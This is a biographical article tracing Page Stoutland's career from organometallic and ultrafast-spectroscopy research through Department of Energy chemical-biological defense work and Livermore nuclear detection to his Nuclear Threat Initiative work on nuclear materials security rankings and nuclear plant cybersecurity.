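# Page Stoutland: career from national laboratory chemist to vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative

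## Stoutland's career in outline and his research as a chemist

Page O. Stoutland is an American chemist who worked at two US nuclear weapons laboratories and in the Department of Energy before moving to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in 2010, where he became vice president for scientific and technical affairs and later a consultant. NTI is a Washington nonprofit that former senator Sam Nunn and media owner Ted Turner founded in 2001 to reduce nuclear, biological and other catastrophic threats. Stoutland's early research was on how metal atoms break chemical bonds.

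The national laboratories are research centers owned by the Department of Energy. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design nuclear weapons. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Science & Technology Review*, a contractor operates Livermore for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. Livermore, which dates from 1952, also lists terrorism, energy shortages and climate change among the dangers it works on (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2025), and Los Alamos also supported basic research, including Stoutland's work in chemistry.

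NTI's staff profile, *Page Stoutland, Ph.D*, lists his posts in order but gives almost no years. The dates marked "about" in this table are estimates counted back from 2010.

| When | Where | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| No year given | St. Olaf College, Northfield, Minnesota | Bachelor's degree |
| No year given; papers from 1985 to 1988 | University of California, Berkeley | Doctorate in chemistry |
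| Two years after the doctorate | Stanford University | National Institutes of Health postdoctoral fellow |
| By 1992, until about 1996 | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Research in infrared spectroscopy |
| About 1996 to about 2000 | Department of Energy, Washington | Director of the Chemical and Biological Nonproliferation Program (CBNP) |
| About 2000 to 2010 | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Senior posts, including division leader for radiological and nuclear countermeasures, program director for domestic security and director of strategy |
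| From 2010 | NTI | Vice president, then consultant |

The CBNP dealt with defense against chemical and biological attack. NTI and other later sources call it the Chemical and Biological National Security Program. An early biography from the European Leadership Network describes Stoutland as in charge of nuclear materials security at NTI and does not mention the cyber threats that later took up much of his time. He was still a vice president when NTI marked its 20th anniversary. NTI does not say when he became a consultant, but its profile of him is now headed "Former Consultant", so that role has also ended.

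In the anniversary interview, Stoutland told NTI that he had spent nearly 20 years at the laboratories and four in government. If those periods were separate, they would add up to almost 24 years before 2010 and put him at a laboratory by about 1986. But *Some Problems in the Oxidative Addition and Binding of an Ethylene* (Silvestre, Calhorda and colleagues, 1986), which Stoutland coauthored, gives his address as Berkeley in January of that year, and he had not yet spent his two years at Stanford. The four years in Washington therefore probably fall within the 20. He has described them as a one-year assignment that grew, which suggests that he stayed on the Los Alamos staff for at least part of the time. He may also have counted his graduate research, some of which took place at Lawrence Berkeley, another national laboratory.

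### Iridium and ethylene

Alkanes, which contain only carbon and hydrogen joined by single bonds, make up a large share of the world's petroleum and natural gas. Chemists would like to convert them into more useful compounds, but few substances react with their carbon-hydrogen bonds. Bengali, Arndtsen and colleagues (1995), in *Activation of carbon-hydrogen bonds in alkanes and other organic molecules*, trace one solution to 1982, when Robert Bergman's group at Berkeley and a group under W. A. G. Graham each found an iridium compound that reacts directly with these bonds. In Bergman's compound, light removes two hydrogen atoms from the iridium, leaving it short of electrons. The iridium then inserts itself between a carbon atom and its hydrogen and bonds to both.

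Stoutland and Bergman studied how the same iridium fragment reacts with ethylene, a molecule with four hydrogens and two carbons joined by a double bond. The fragment can bind to the double bond and share its electrons, which gives a π-complex. Or it can insert into one of the four carbon-hydrogen bonds, which gives a vinyl hydride, where the iridium is bonded to both a hydrogen atom and the rest of the ethylene.

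Most chemists would have guessed that the vinyl hydride forms by way of the π-complex. The double bond is rich in electrons, which the iridium attracts, so the metal should bind to the double bond first and then move to a nearby carbon-hydrogen bond. Silvestre and colleagues noted that several research groups had assumed such a first step, and that Jones and Feher had experimental support for it in the reaction of a rhodium compound with benzene.

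Stoutland and Bergman first challenged this picture in a 1985 paper and published a fuller study in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1988. They started from an iridium compound that already held a hydrogen atom and a six-carbon ring. Heating it to between 130 and 160 °C drove these off together as cyclohexane and left the reactive fragment, which reacted with ethylene to give two parts vinyl hydride to one part π-complex. When they heated the vinyl hydride above 180 °C, all of it turned into π-complex, which is therefore the more stable compound, though the iridium forms less of it at first.

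To learn what happens before the bond breaks, they used isotopes. Deuterium is hydrogen with an extra neutron and about twice the mass. A bond between carbon and deuterium takes slightly more energy to break than one between carbon and ordinary hydrogen, so a reaction that breaks such bonds usually runs slower with deuterium. The isotope effect is the ratio of the two rates,

$$\frac{k_{\mathrm{H}}}{k_{\mathrm{D}}},$$

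where $k_{\mathrm{H}}$ is the rate constant with hydrogen and $k_{\mathrm{D}}$ the one with deuterium. A value of 1 means that the reaction has no preference.

Stoutland and Bergman measured this ratio in two ways. In one experiment, each ethylene molecule carried two hydrogens and two deuteriums, so the iridium could react with a bond to either one in the same molecule. The ratio was 1.18 ± 0.03. In the other, they mixed ordinary ethylene with ethylene in which deuterium had replaced all four hydrogens, so the iridium could react with either kind of molecule. The ratio was then 1.49 ± 0.08.

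The two ratios differ by more than the experimental error, so the iridium must bind an ethylene molecule before it breaks a bond. If it inserted into the bond in one step, the ratios should be about equal, because the same event would determine both which molecule reacts and which bond breaks. Iridium bound to a half-deuterated molecule can still break either a carbon-hydrogen or a carbon-deuterium bond, but if it is bound to a fully deuterated one, it has to release that molecule and bind another before it can break a carbon-hydrogen bond.

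The reaction therefore goes through an intermediate, and the heating experiment shows why it cannot be the π-complex. Even the downhill change from vinyl hydride to π-complex needs temperatures above 180 °C. The reverse change is uphill and has a still higher barrier, so at 130 to 160 °C the π-complex does not turn into the vinyl hydride. Stoutland and Bergman also measured the isotope effect for forming the π-complex, which was in the opposite direction, at 0.82 ± 0.05. This fits a single intermediate that leads to both products, because if deuterium slows the step to the vinyl hydride, more of the intermediate is left to become the π-complex.

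The intermediate's structure is harder to determine. Between the two experimental papers, Stoutland and Bergman had worked with the theoretical chemist Roald Hoffmann's group at Cornell to calculate the energies along the reaction path. Silvestre and colleagues found that ethylene approaches most favorably with one hydrogen pointing straight at the metal, and that the vinyl hydride and the π-complex form through separate transition states. They warned that their method handles the making and breaking of bonds poorly. It put the π-complex slightly lower in energy than the vinyl hydride, as in the experiments, but they called this agreement "probably fortuitous".

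Later experiments made the idea of a loosely held intermediate more plausible. In *Competition between Intramolecular and Intermolecular C-H Activation in Iridium Ethene Complexes*, Bell, Brough and colleagues (1993) started from π-complexes and used light to detach the ethylene from the metal. They proposed that the ethylene stays next to the iridium in a "cage complex", which they treated as equivalent to the intermediate from the 1988 study. With one such compound in toluene at 188 kelvin, the iridium inserted into its own ethylene about five times as often as into the solvent. At 273 kelvin, it did each about equally often. A cold, thick liquid should keep the ethylene close by, but temperature mattered more than thickness, and they concluded that the cage explained only part of what they saw.

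Bergman's group later detected such a complex directly in a different system. Bengali and colleagues fired a laser at a rhodium compound in liquid krypton and followed the reaction by its infrared absorption. With a deuterated alkane at −108 °C, they could barely distinguish two short-lived signals, from rhodium bound to krypton and rhodium weakly bound to the alkane, before the metal broke the bond. This is good evidence that weakly bound complexes come before insertion in such reactions, but it applies to iridium and ethylene only by analogy.

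### Picosecond infrared spectroscopy at Los Alamos

At Los Alamos, Stoutland also used lasers to start reactions and infrared light to observe them, but on much shorter timescales. He told NTI that building and using the apparatus was among the more interesting work of his laboratory years, and that he missed it after he moved on. The group used it to study biological molecules and polymer films of interest for imaging, "sort of next-generation laser printers". Stoutland published on ultrafast infrared spectroscopy with R. Brian Dyer and William Woodruff in *Science* in 1992. He worked on the polymer films with Thomas Lippert and Andrew Koskelo.

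The method works because each kind of chemical bond vibrates at its own frequencies and absorbs infrared light at those frequencies. Chemists give the position of an absorption band in wavenumbers (cm⁻¹), the number of waves that fit into a centimeter. When a bond breaks, its band disappears, and when a new bond forms, a new band appears. To follow these changes, the experimenters use two laser pulses. A "pump" pulse starts the reaction, and after a set delay a weaker infrared "probe" pulse passes through the sample and shows which bands are present. Repeating the pair with longer and longer delays gives a series of snapshots. The delays are measured in picoseconds, or trillionths of a second.

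The Los Alamos report *Picosecond infrared spectroscopy as probe for photochemical or thermal reactions* describes two ways of starting a reaction in a solid. An ultraviolet pulse can excite the reacting molecule itself, or a near-infrared pulse can excite a dye mixed into the sample, which turns the light into heat almost at once. Heat and light led to similar reactions in the test case, but the product bands differed in position, height and width, which the researchers attributed to side reactions and the temperature.

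The films were a model for photoresists, light-sensitive coatings for making electronic circuits and printing plates. Light shone through a pattern makes the exposed parts of the coating soluble in an alkaline solution, which washes them away. In a widely used class of photoresists, the active ingredient is a diazoketone, a molecule with a pair of nitrogen atoms that light can split off. The remaining atoms then regroup (the Wolff rearrangement) into a ketene, a reactive molecule that combines with water to form an acid, which dissolves in the alkaline solution.

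*Laser-induced Reactions in a Deep UV Resist System* (1996) describes how one such compound, 5-diazo Meldrum's acid, reacted in a film of the clear plastic PMMA. The researchers hit the film with a 60-picosecond ultraviolet pulse. The diazo group's band at 2172 cm⁻¹ faded immediately, and a new band appeared at 2161 cm⁻¹, which they assigned to the ketene. The new band rose as fast as the instrument could follow and was still there 6 nanoseconds later. After correcting for the length of the pulses, they estimated that the ketene formed with a time constant below 20 picoseconds.

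That figure is an upper limit, and the reaction may be much faster. Assigning the new band also takes care, because it is 29 cm⁻¹ wide and only 11 cm⁻¹ from the one that vanished, so the two overlap. The signal kept growing in proportion to the laser power even above the level at which ablation begins, when a strong laser pulse blasts material off the surface. From this the researchers inferred that the material leaves the film only after 6 nanoseconds. If so, the reaction is over well before the surface starts to break apart.

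The Los Alamos group could not tell with a 60-picosecond pulse whether the nitrogen leaves and the atoms regroup in one motion, or whether a short-lived carbene, a molecule with an electron-poor carbon atom, forms in between. Steinbacher, Roeding and colleagues (2014), in *Ultrafast photofragment ion spectroscopy of the Wolff rearrangement in 5-diazo Meldrum's acid*, later studied the same compound as a gas with femtosecond pulses (a femtosecond is a thousandth of a picosecond). They could tell ketene from carbene and found signs that the carbene goes through a second rearrangement. Phelps and Orr-Ewing, in *Direct Observation of Ylide and Enol Intermediates*, studied a related diazo compound with ultrafast infrared spectroscopy, much as the Los Alamos group had, and described both a one-step route to the ketene and a stepwise one through carbenes.

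### Election as a fellow in 2018

Stoutland left this research for the Department of Energy's new program on chemical and biological defense. He received the main scientific honor on his record much later, in 2018, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) elected him a fellow. He was one of 416 fellows elected that year, according to the research honor society Sigma Xi (2018). NTI's *Dr. Page Stoutland Elected Lifetime Fellow of the American Association* attributes his election to "extraordinary achievements in advancing science" and a range of accomplishments in chemistry.

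The quoted phrase reveals little about Stoutland, because MBL's *AAAS Rosette pin*, a notice from the Marine Biological Laboratory in Massachusetts, uses the same words for alumni elected that year in biology, medicine and neuroscience. The reference to chemistry is more specific, but NTI named no discovery or paper to go with it. The polymer-film work was by then more than 20 years old, and Stoutland had spent most of the time since in program management and nuclear policy.

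## Chemical and biological defense at the Department of Energy, and homeland security at Livermore

Stoutland told NTI that he did basic science at Los Alamos, but that the laboratory's main business was national security. As a chemist, he grew interested in the problem of chemical and biological weapons. The Department of Energy had just started a program to develop defenses against them, and he went to Washington on a one-year assignment to help with it. He stayed four years, during which he became the program's director.

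He held that post when he testified on March 22, 2000, to a House subcommittee chaired by Christopher Shays of Connecticut. Shays wanted to know whether federal agencies were duplicating one another's research on chemical and biological defense, and whether police and firefighters would get anything they could use. Stoutland traced the CBNP to the Defense Against Weapons of Mass Destruction Act, which Congress passed in 1996 (House Committee on Government Reform, *Combating Terrorism*, 2000). The program began in fiscal 1997.

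The program had three parts. Analytical studies compared ways of defending a population, to find where new technology would help most. Technology development, the core of the program, covered detectors, the biology of dangerous microbes and toxins, computer models of how an agent spreads, and decontamination. Stoutland wanted major improvements from it within three to five years. Demonstrations then combined the pieces into prototype systems at real sites, because he thought that usually only a whole system could solve a problem. The program left suits, masks and medical treatment to other agencies.

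Stoutland gave a handheld chemical laboratory as an example of a new detector. A gas chromatograph identifies substances by how long they take to pass through a long, narrow column, and the usual instrument is the size of a microwave oven. Researchers at the national laboratories had etched a meter-long column into a square centimeter of silicon. Shays recalled that alarms had gone off so often in the Gulf War that soldiers learned to ignore them. Stoutland said the goal was one false alarm in 10,000 measurements, and that a prototype would be tested with live chemical agents that summer.

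The program's budget grew from $17 million in fiscal 1997 to $40 million in fiscal 2000, according to the Department of Energy's first annual report on the CBNP, published the same month. For fiscal 2001, Stoutland was asking for $42 million, all of it for research and demonstrations. Carmen Spencer, who ran the Defense Department's program, was asking for $836 million, with $362 million for research and $474 million to equip the armed forces.

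### Requirements, and who was in charge

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had just reviewed four of these research programs, including Stoutland's. Kwai-Cheung Chan of GAO told the subcommittee that an agency should first establish which weapons attackers are likely to use, then work out what capabilities a defense needs, and only then choose projects. Chan said the Department of Energy had instead begun by asking how to make the best use of its scientists. The department's annual report partly supports his claim, because it describes the program choosing its focus by matching the country's needs to the laboratories' strengths.

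Stoutland agreed that no formal requirements existed for civilian defense. In the armed forces, commanders say what they need and an established process turns this into specifications. A city has police officers, firefighters, doctors and subway managers, who all want different things. Stoutland said he and others had considered the matter, but it was hard to find one set of requirements that would serve all these users and still give researchers a meaningful target. He relied on the FBI, the defense and intelligence agencies and public health assessments for information about the threat.

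Energy officials had told GAO's Sushil Sharma more bluntly that civilian users "really don't know what they want", which he considered only partly true. Sharma said everyone needs detectors, protection and decontamination, and an interagency group was already inviting responders from every state to open meetings. Stoutland preferred to let users host a demonstration and to learn their needs as the work went along, which is a good way to identify the needs of one subway but a slow way to identify those of the whole country.

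Shays asked each witness how the civilian threat differed from the military one. Stoutland said that terrorists in a city could use a wider range of substances, including industrial chemicals. They would probably release them in confined spaces such as buildings and subways, where vapors from ordinary materials can set off a detector. He added that the people using the equipment would have different training from soldiers. Emergency workers had also told him that they would not tolerate false alarms, whereas soldiers can put on masks while they check whether an alarm is real.

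Donald Kerr, who headed the FBI's laboratory, thought the two threats were nearly the same. Military planners also worried about fighting in cities, and the lists of likely agents matched except for some industrial chemicals such as chlorine. This is compatible with most of what Stoutland said, since he mainly argued that a detector built for a battlefield might be useless in a subway station, rather than that the poisons differed.

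Shays then asked who in the government coordinated military and civilian research. No one answered at once, and Shays called the pause "very telling". Spencer named Richard Clarke, the President's coordinator for counterterrorism, but added that the White House working groups had no authority to make decisions. He thought the real gap was the lack of a national architecture, an agreed statement of what defenses the country wanted and which agency should develop them.

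Stoutland agreed. He said that scientists in the different agencies talked regularly and were not duplicating projects, but that they lacked "a high-level architecture for where we are going". When Shays asked who should coordinate the work, he also named Clarke and declined to propose a new mechanism. He said the hard part was connecting the agencies that had the scientists with those that would have to respond to an attack. One improvement he reported was that the Energy and Defense departments had formed a group to draw up joint research plans, at the urging of his under secretary, Ernest Moniz, who later headed NTI, and Moniz's counterpart at Defense.

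Stoutland was counting on the Defense of Cities Study to supply the architecture. His program and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had begun the study in fiscal 1999. The analysts imagined an attack on a city and plotted how many people it would expose, infect and kill over time. They could then estimate how many casualties a defense would prevent, depending on when it took effect. They drew these curves for anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, for smallpox, which does, and for the nerve agent sarin.

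The first phase ended in October 1999. The Department of Energy reported that early detection was the most important element because it triggers the rest of the response. It also found that protection combined with medical care can save more people than either alone, a result it called intuitive. The harder questions, including what each defense would cost, were left for a second phase. A finished study could only have compared the options, and policymakers would still have had to decide how much protection to buy. The department thought a central decision was unlikely because so many federal, state, local and private bodies were involved.

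Shays worried that local responders did not have the equipment yet. Stoutland said that the Department of Energy developed and tested devices but left it to companies to manufacture them and to cities to buy them. Responders around the country would receive a handheld biological detector to try out that year, with six to be provided in all, according to the annual report. Shays pointed out that the responders did not have these detectors yet, and Stoutland conceded the point. Kerr said that the FBI was buying protective gear and simple radiation detectors for local agencies, but had no biological detector to give them. Stoutland's best example of work already helping local agencies was the subways, where transit agencies were using the program's results to improve their emergency plans.

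### PROTECT in the Washington Metro

The subway project, PROTECT (Program for Response Options and Technology Enhancements for Chemical/Biological Terrorism), was a response to the 1995 attack in which members of a Japanese cult released sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing about a dozen people and injuring more than 5,000. According to Government Executive's *The Bug Net* (2002), emergency teams did not enter the contaminated parts of the subway for 45 minutes, while moving trains spread the gas.

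Stoutland's program supported PROTECT, but others conceived it and did the technical work. Metro's chief executive told METRO Magazine that the system's police chief, who had taken the Tokyo attack as a warning, initiated the project. Argonne and Sandia, two more Department of Energy laboratories, began working on it with Metro in 1998.

The engineers first had to learn how air moves underground. A train pushes air ahead of it and pulls air behind it, so a gas released in one station can soon reach the next. In September 1999 they released smoke 16 times in a Metro station, both with and without trains running, and measured where it went. They used the results to decide where to put detectors and to improve their computer models, which had to account for particles settling on walls and trains carrying an agent away inside their cars. In one simulation, a large part of a biological agent eventually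 escaped through openings to the street, so a model of the subway alone could not show who was in danger.

They also needed detectors that could survive the dust in subway air, since manufacturers had designed them for open battlefields. The team chose three commercial models for a long trial in the station. When a detector went off, cameras would let the control center check whether people were collapsing, and software would predict the spread of the gas and recommend what to do with trains, fans and passengers. Stoutland told the subcommittee that a demonstration in one station would follow in 2001 and a network of five stations in 2002.

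He left for Livermore in about 2000, before the main results came in. The one-station demonstration took place at night in December 2001, while the station was closed. According to Sandia Lab News' *PROTECTing against chem-bio terrorism*, an actor spilled water in place of a chemical agent, Argonne modeled the plume, and a Sandia researcher simulated the detectors' response. The exercise therefore tested the emergency workers and the software but not the sensors, which had by then been in the station for nearly two years, with mixed results. A Metro police sergeant told Government Executive that there had been few false alarms, but still too many. An Argonne engineer said that the manufacturer had since fixed the false alarms and a problem with dirt.

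After the attacks of September 11, 2001, money was no longer the main obstacle. METRO Magazine's *D.C. Metro to activate chemical sensors* (2001) reported that sensors would start operating in two downtown stations in January 2002 and that Congress had approved $15 million to extend the system to 12 stations. But the formal demonstration in several stations fell behind schedule. The National Nuclear Security Administration's fact sheet *PROTECT* (April 2002) gives the planned date as 2003, a year later than Stoutland had told Congress.

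Argonne National Laboratory's *Subway emergency response time slashed* (2003) describes the best-known result. In a Washington Metro test that used smoke in place of a toxic chemical, the response time fell from 35 minutes to five. Argonne did not explain how it arrived at the 35-minute figure or which action it counted as the response, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But the Department of Energy had estimated that each minute saved could spare tens to hundreds of lives, and by that estimate even a much smaller improvement would be valuable.

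PROTECT stayed in use after its federally funded demonstration. WMATA, the authority that runs the Metro, told the Senate that it had moved the sensors from testing into regular operation after September 11. In 2010 it gave Smiths Detection a five-year contract to maintain the system and add radiation detection (METRO Magazine, 2010). Metro's chief was still describing the system to Congress in 2011, according to Progressive Railroading.

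The CBNP's other demonstration in 2000, a system called BASIS for detecting airborne microbes at large public events, came into wider use. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Homeland Security* (2004), an insert in the laboratory's newspaper, Livermore and Los Alamos deployed it at the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. The new Department of Homeland Security then adapted it for BioWatch, which began monitoring the air in many cities in early 2003. Both systems required a lot of labor because workers had to collect filters from the sampling stations and carry them to a laboratory.

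### Nuclear detection at Livermore

By then Stoutland was at Livermore, but his work had shifted from chemical and biological weapons to nuclear ones. He held posts there in nuclear countermeasures, domestic security and strategy, and NTI says he played an important part in developing and leading the laboratory's homeland security programs after September 11.

According to the laboratory's newspaper, Livermore formed a Homeland Security Organization in December 2002 to work with the new Department of Homeland Security, and by 2004 homeland security money was paying for more than 200 full-time employees. In May 2004 Wayne Shotts, the organization's acting director, reorganized it into five programs to match the department's missions. Stoutland led the program for nuclear and radiological countermeasures, and Pat Fitch led the chemical and biological one. Stoutland was also a deputy in the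 division that worked on preventing proliferation and terrorism. The program leaders' main job was to connect the department's projects with the scientists in the divisions who carried them out.

Livermore's homeland security work at the time included a project to screen cargo containers for highly enriched uranium or plutonium hidden by terrorists. More than six million containers entered the United States each year, and inspectors opened only about 2 percent of them at the ports. *Screening Cargo Containers to Remove a Terrorist Threat*, a May 2004 article from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, names Dennis Slaughter as the project leader and does not mention Stoutland. The Department of Homeland Security funded the work, so it probably fell within Stoutland's program, but Slaughter's team and its partners at Berkeley did the design and experiments.

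Even moderate shielding can hide the radiation that highly enriched uranium gives off on its own, so the team planned to have a truck tow a suspicious container over a machine that fires neutrons into it. The neutrons would split some of the atoms in any uranium or plutonium inside, and the fragments would keep giving off gamma rays briefly. The truck would then pass between two banks of detectors, much as in a car wash.

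The researchers first planned to count the neutrons that the fragments also release after a short delay. But hydrogen absorbs neutrons, and food, wood and plastics contain a lot of it. Stanley Prussin, a nuclear engineer at Berkeley, suggested looking for high-energy gamma rays instead, because they are about 1,000 times more likely to escape through such cargo. The team tested the idea on samples of uranium and plutonium at Lawrence Berkeley, and then on 22 kilograms of natural uranium in a laboratory at Livermore that housed a real shipping container. The gamma rays were strong enough to detect.

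The team aimed to detect five kilograms of highly enriched uranium or one kilogram of plutonium in about a minute, while missing no more than about 1 percent of real threats and falsely flagging no more than about 1 percent of harmless containers. As in the subway, false alarms could make the system unworkable. At 300 containers a day, a 1 percent rate would mean three needless searches daily, and Adam Bernstein, who led the design of the detectors, thought a port might not accept even one a day. The team planned to finish a research prototype in 2005 and have a commercial version at a port in 2006.

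## Nuclear materials, nuclear plants and public data at NTI

Stoutland joined NTI in 2010 because he wanted a place to try new ideas. He told NTI that he knew what the laboratories and the government contributed to national security, but that neither was "particularly nimble". He also liked NTI's willingness to work with foreigners, and he later described productive meetings with Russian and Chinese experts and officials, including on the security of nuclear materials. He cited ranking countries on that security as work that only an independent organization could do. NTI's 2012 ranking placed Japan below Belarus, a result that a US agency would have found awkward to publish.

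### Ranking countries on nuclear materials

Terrorists would need highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium to build a nuclear bomb. In 2012 these materials were at hundreds of sites in 32 countries, and no international body was responsible for guarding them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian facilities to check whether material is missing, but these inspections do not prevent theft. Governments had not agreed on which precautions matter most.

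NTI published its Nuclear Materials Security Index (NTI, 2012) to start that discussion, two months before national leaders met in Seoul for the second Nuclear Security Summit. Sam Nunn had seen the need for the index, and NTI's president, Joan Rohlfing, had worked out the concept. Stoutland and his colleague Deepti Choubey led the project. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the business research arm of *The Economist*, gathered the data and built the scoring model, and an international panel of experts helped set the weights.

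The main ranking covered every country with at least one kilogram of weapons-usable material. NTI counted uranium enriched to 20 percent or more in U-235, separated plutonium, and the plutonium in fresh mixed-oxide reactor fuel. It ranked another 144 countries separately on three of the five categories, because smugglers could hide in them or pass through. The EIU scored 18 indicators, made up of 51 smaller ones, and combined them into category scores from 0 to 100 (best). The overall score is a weighted average of the category scores. The weights below are rounded.

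| Category | Weight | Australia | United Kingdom | India | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities and sites | 15% | 96 | 12 | 20 | 51 |
| Security and control measures | 31% | 100 | 100 | 60 | 55 |
| Global norms | 15% | 92 | 100 | 65 | 7 |
| Domestic commitments and capacity | 15% | 100 | 97 | 50 | 3 |
| Societal factors | 23% | 81 | 68 | 43 | 45 |
| Overall score | | 94 | 79 | 49 | 37 |
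| Rank | | 1 | 10 (tied) | 28 | 32 |

A country lost points for holding more material at more sites. The global norms category covered treaties, voluntary commitments and transparency. The domestic category covered national laws and whether the country had an independent regulator. Societal factors included corruption, political instability and groups that might want the material.

The most heavily weighted category was the hardest to measure, because countries rightly keep the details of their guards and locks secret. The EIU scored laws and regulations instead, assuming that countries with strict rules also have strong protection. It could not find these rules for Israel, Iran, Pakistan and North Korea, so it used estimates of how capable their armed forces were. NTI offered all 32 governments a briefing and a chance to correct the data, and more than half reviewed the data.

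Australia ranked first in the index and North Korea last. Britain ranked highest among the nuclear-armed states despite having the lowest score of all for quantities and sites. The United States tied for 13th and would have come second without its large stocks and many sites, according to Physics Today's *Scorecard shows wide disparity in the security of world's weapons materials* (2012). Vietnam tied for first on quantities but came 29th overall, partly because it had no independent regulator, as the Carnegie Moscow Center noted after the index's launch there.

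Press coverage forced officials of some ranked countries to take a position, according to *How Accurate is the NTI Nuclear Materials Security Index?* from the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA), a New Delhi research group funded by India's Ministry of Defence. The most detailed criticism came from two IDSA researchers, writing for themselves and not for the government. In *The Problems with the NTI Ranking on Nuclear Security*, Sastry and Nayan (2012) objected that India ranked below countries like Austria because of its stockpile size and number of sites, although a country that builds more sites usually adds security too. The scores support this only in part. If India had matched Australia on quantities and sites, its total would have risen from 49 to about 61 and its rank from 28th to 25th.

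They also asked why the ranking started at one kilogram when a credible weapon needs at least five kilograms of plutonium or 25 of highly enriched uranium. NTI replied that the threshold came from IAEA guidance. They answered that if NTI was worried that terrorists might collect small amounts from several countries, then countries with less than a kilogram mattered too. But the threshold determines which countries are in the table and does not affect the score of a country like India.

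NTI and the Indian government disagreed mainly about transparency, which the government held to contradict nuclear security. NTI gave points to countries that declared their stocks, published the outlines of their security rules and invited outside reviews. Sastry and Nayan explained that India, China, Israel and Pakistan keep their stockpiles secret for deterrence, and that a country that revealed a small arsenal might face pressure at home to match a larger rival. Nunn replied that NTI did not want anyone to publish the security practices at individual sites, but that governments could share a good deal of other information.

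Stoutland said that if India were as transparent as Britain, it would rise from 26th to sixth in the global norms category, according to India Environment Portal's *India's n-materials among less secure in world*. That category counted for only 15 percent of the overall score, so India's total would have risen by about four points, enough to overtake only China.

Two other objections are harder to answer. Sastry and Nayan pointed out that missing data about a country does not mean its security is poor, and argued that NTI should have put such countries in a separate group. The EIU used military strength to judge four countries, but this is a poor substitute for knowing how a country protects its plutonium, so their scores deserve less confidence. NTI also gave points for supporting the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), which it had helped to found and whose director, Roger Howsley,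 sat on the expert panel. NTI answered that it believed in the institute's mission, but that does not resolve the conflict of interest.

At the Moscow launch, Stoutland warned against reading the index as a simple scorecard of countries to praise or condemn. But Howsley thought it was powerful because countries would want to climb the rankings. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel told Physics Today that the index was "well done" and might lead some countries to tighten their controls, but he guessed that the leaders in Seoul would be too polite to bring it up.

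### The end of the summits

The summits ended in 2016 with a fourth meeting, in Washington. In an interview for The Cipher Brief's *Obama's Final Nuclear Security Summit*, Stoutland said the original goal had been to secure all vulnerable nuclear materials, but the leaders had never precisely defined "secure" or "vulnerable". He saw a lot of progress over six years and thought the work would continue for as long as the materials existed.

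He said heads of state could push their governments to keep promises but had many other demands on their attention. Much of the work would now pass to organizations such as the IAEA and Interpol, where ministers or lower-ranking officials meet, and he was unsure how effective that would be. Russia's absence disappointed him because the country held large quantities of material and had worked with the United States on the problem for 20 years. Its absence did not affect what the others could promise, though, since countries at the summits made their own commitments without needing the consensus required at the IAEA.

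That year's index gave him reason to worry that progress was slowing. Dalton (2016), in *Index Highlights 'Vulnerable Nations' For Nuclear Security*, reported that 24 countries still had at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material, and that only Uzbekistan had eliminated its stock since the 2014 edition. The number of countries had fallen by seven between the first two editions. India, Japan, the Netherlands, North Korea, Pakistan and Britain had all increased their stocks. NTI (2021) reported 22 countries with such material in the 2020 edition. The summits were pressing governments to give up the same materials, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to the index.

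NTI kept widening the project. The 2020 edition had two rankings for theft and one for sabotage, and the sixth edition covered 175 countries and Taiwan, according to NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology* (2023).

### Cyberattacks on nuclear plants

The 2016 index was also the first to score countries on protecting their nuclear facilities from cyberattack. The EIU asked four questions about each country's laws and regulations, such as whether they require plants to test their defenses. *Outpacing Cyber Threats* (2016), by Van Dine, Assante and Stoutland, reported that 20 of the 47 countries scored zero and 13 got all four points. Like the materials ranking, the scores covered rules, not how well anyone followed them.

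One of their examples was the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. On January 25, 2003, the Slammer worm used a flaw in Microsoft's database software to infect 75,000 servers around the world within 10 minutes. Each infected machine sent copies of the worm to random addresses, and the traffic clogged the networks. The worm carried no code to steal or destroy data.

The company that ran Davis-Besse had a firewall that would have blocked the worm. But a consultant's data line joined the corporate network behind the firewall, and nothing separated that network from the plant's. According to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notice (NRC, 2003), the operators lost their display of safety information at 4:50 p.m. and the plant's process computer by 5:13. The display was out for nearly five hours and the computer for more than six.

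The company had two chances to prevent this. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. In a February 2002 order, the NRC had also warned plant owners about connections that bypass their defenses, but the company's information technology staff dealt with the order without telling the plant's engineers.

The regulator and NTI judged the incident differently. The NRC did not consider it significant, because the worm did not affect the systems that control and protect the reactor. CBS News reported that the reactor had already been shut down for almost a year, after workers found a hole in the steel cap of its pressure vessel. Van Dine and colleagues thought that the same malfunction could have caused a serious problem at a running plant. Operators use the two systems to monitor temperature and pressure during accidents, so the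 malfunction would have been most dangerous if an accident had happened in those same few hours.

NTI had begun to study such threats in 2014. It held meetings in Washington and Vienna the next year and then brought together 20 specialists from the nuclear industry, laboratories, government agencies and consulting firms. Michael Assante of the SANS Institute, an expert on industrial control systems, was the technical lead. Alexandra Van Dine worked in the NTI program that Stoutland ran. Over 12 months the group settled on four priorities:

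- **Institutionalize cybersecurity.** Plants should make it part of daily work for everyone from the chief executive down, as they did with safety after the Three Mile Island accident and with physical security after September 11. At Davis-Besse, this would have meant telling the engineers about the patch and the order.
- **Mount an active defense.** Since some attackers will always get in, analysts should watch the network, detect intruders and expel them. The authors did not mean hacking back.
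- **Reduce complexity.** A plant can have more than a thousand digital components, often with functions that no one there fully understands. Operators should remove what they do not need and consider non-digital equipment for the most critical systems.
- **Pursue transformation.** Governments should pay for research on systems that are hard to hack, including modern analog ones.

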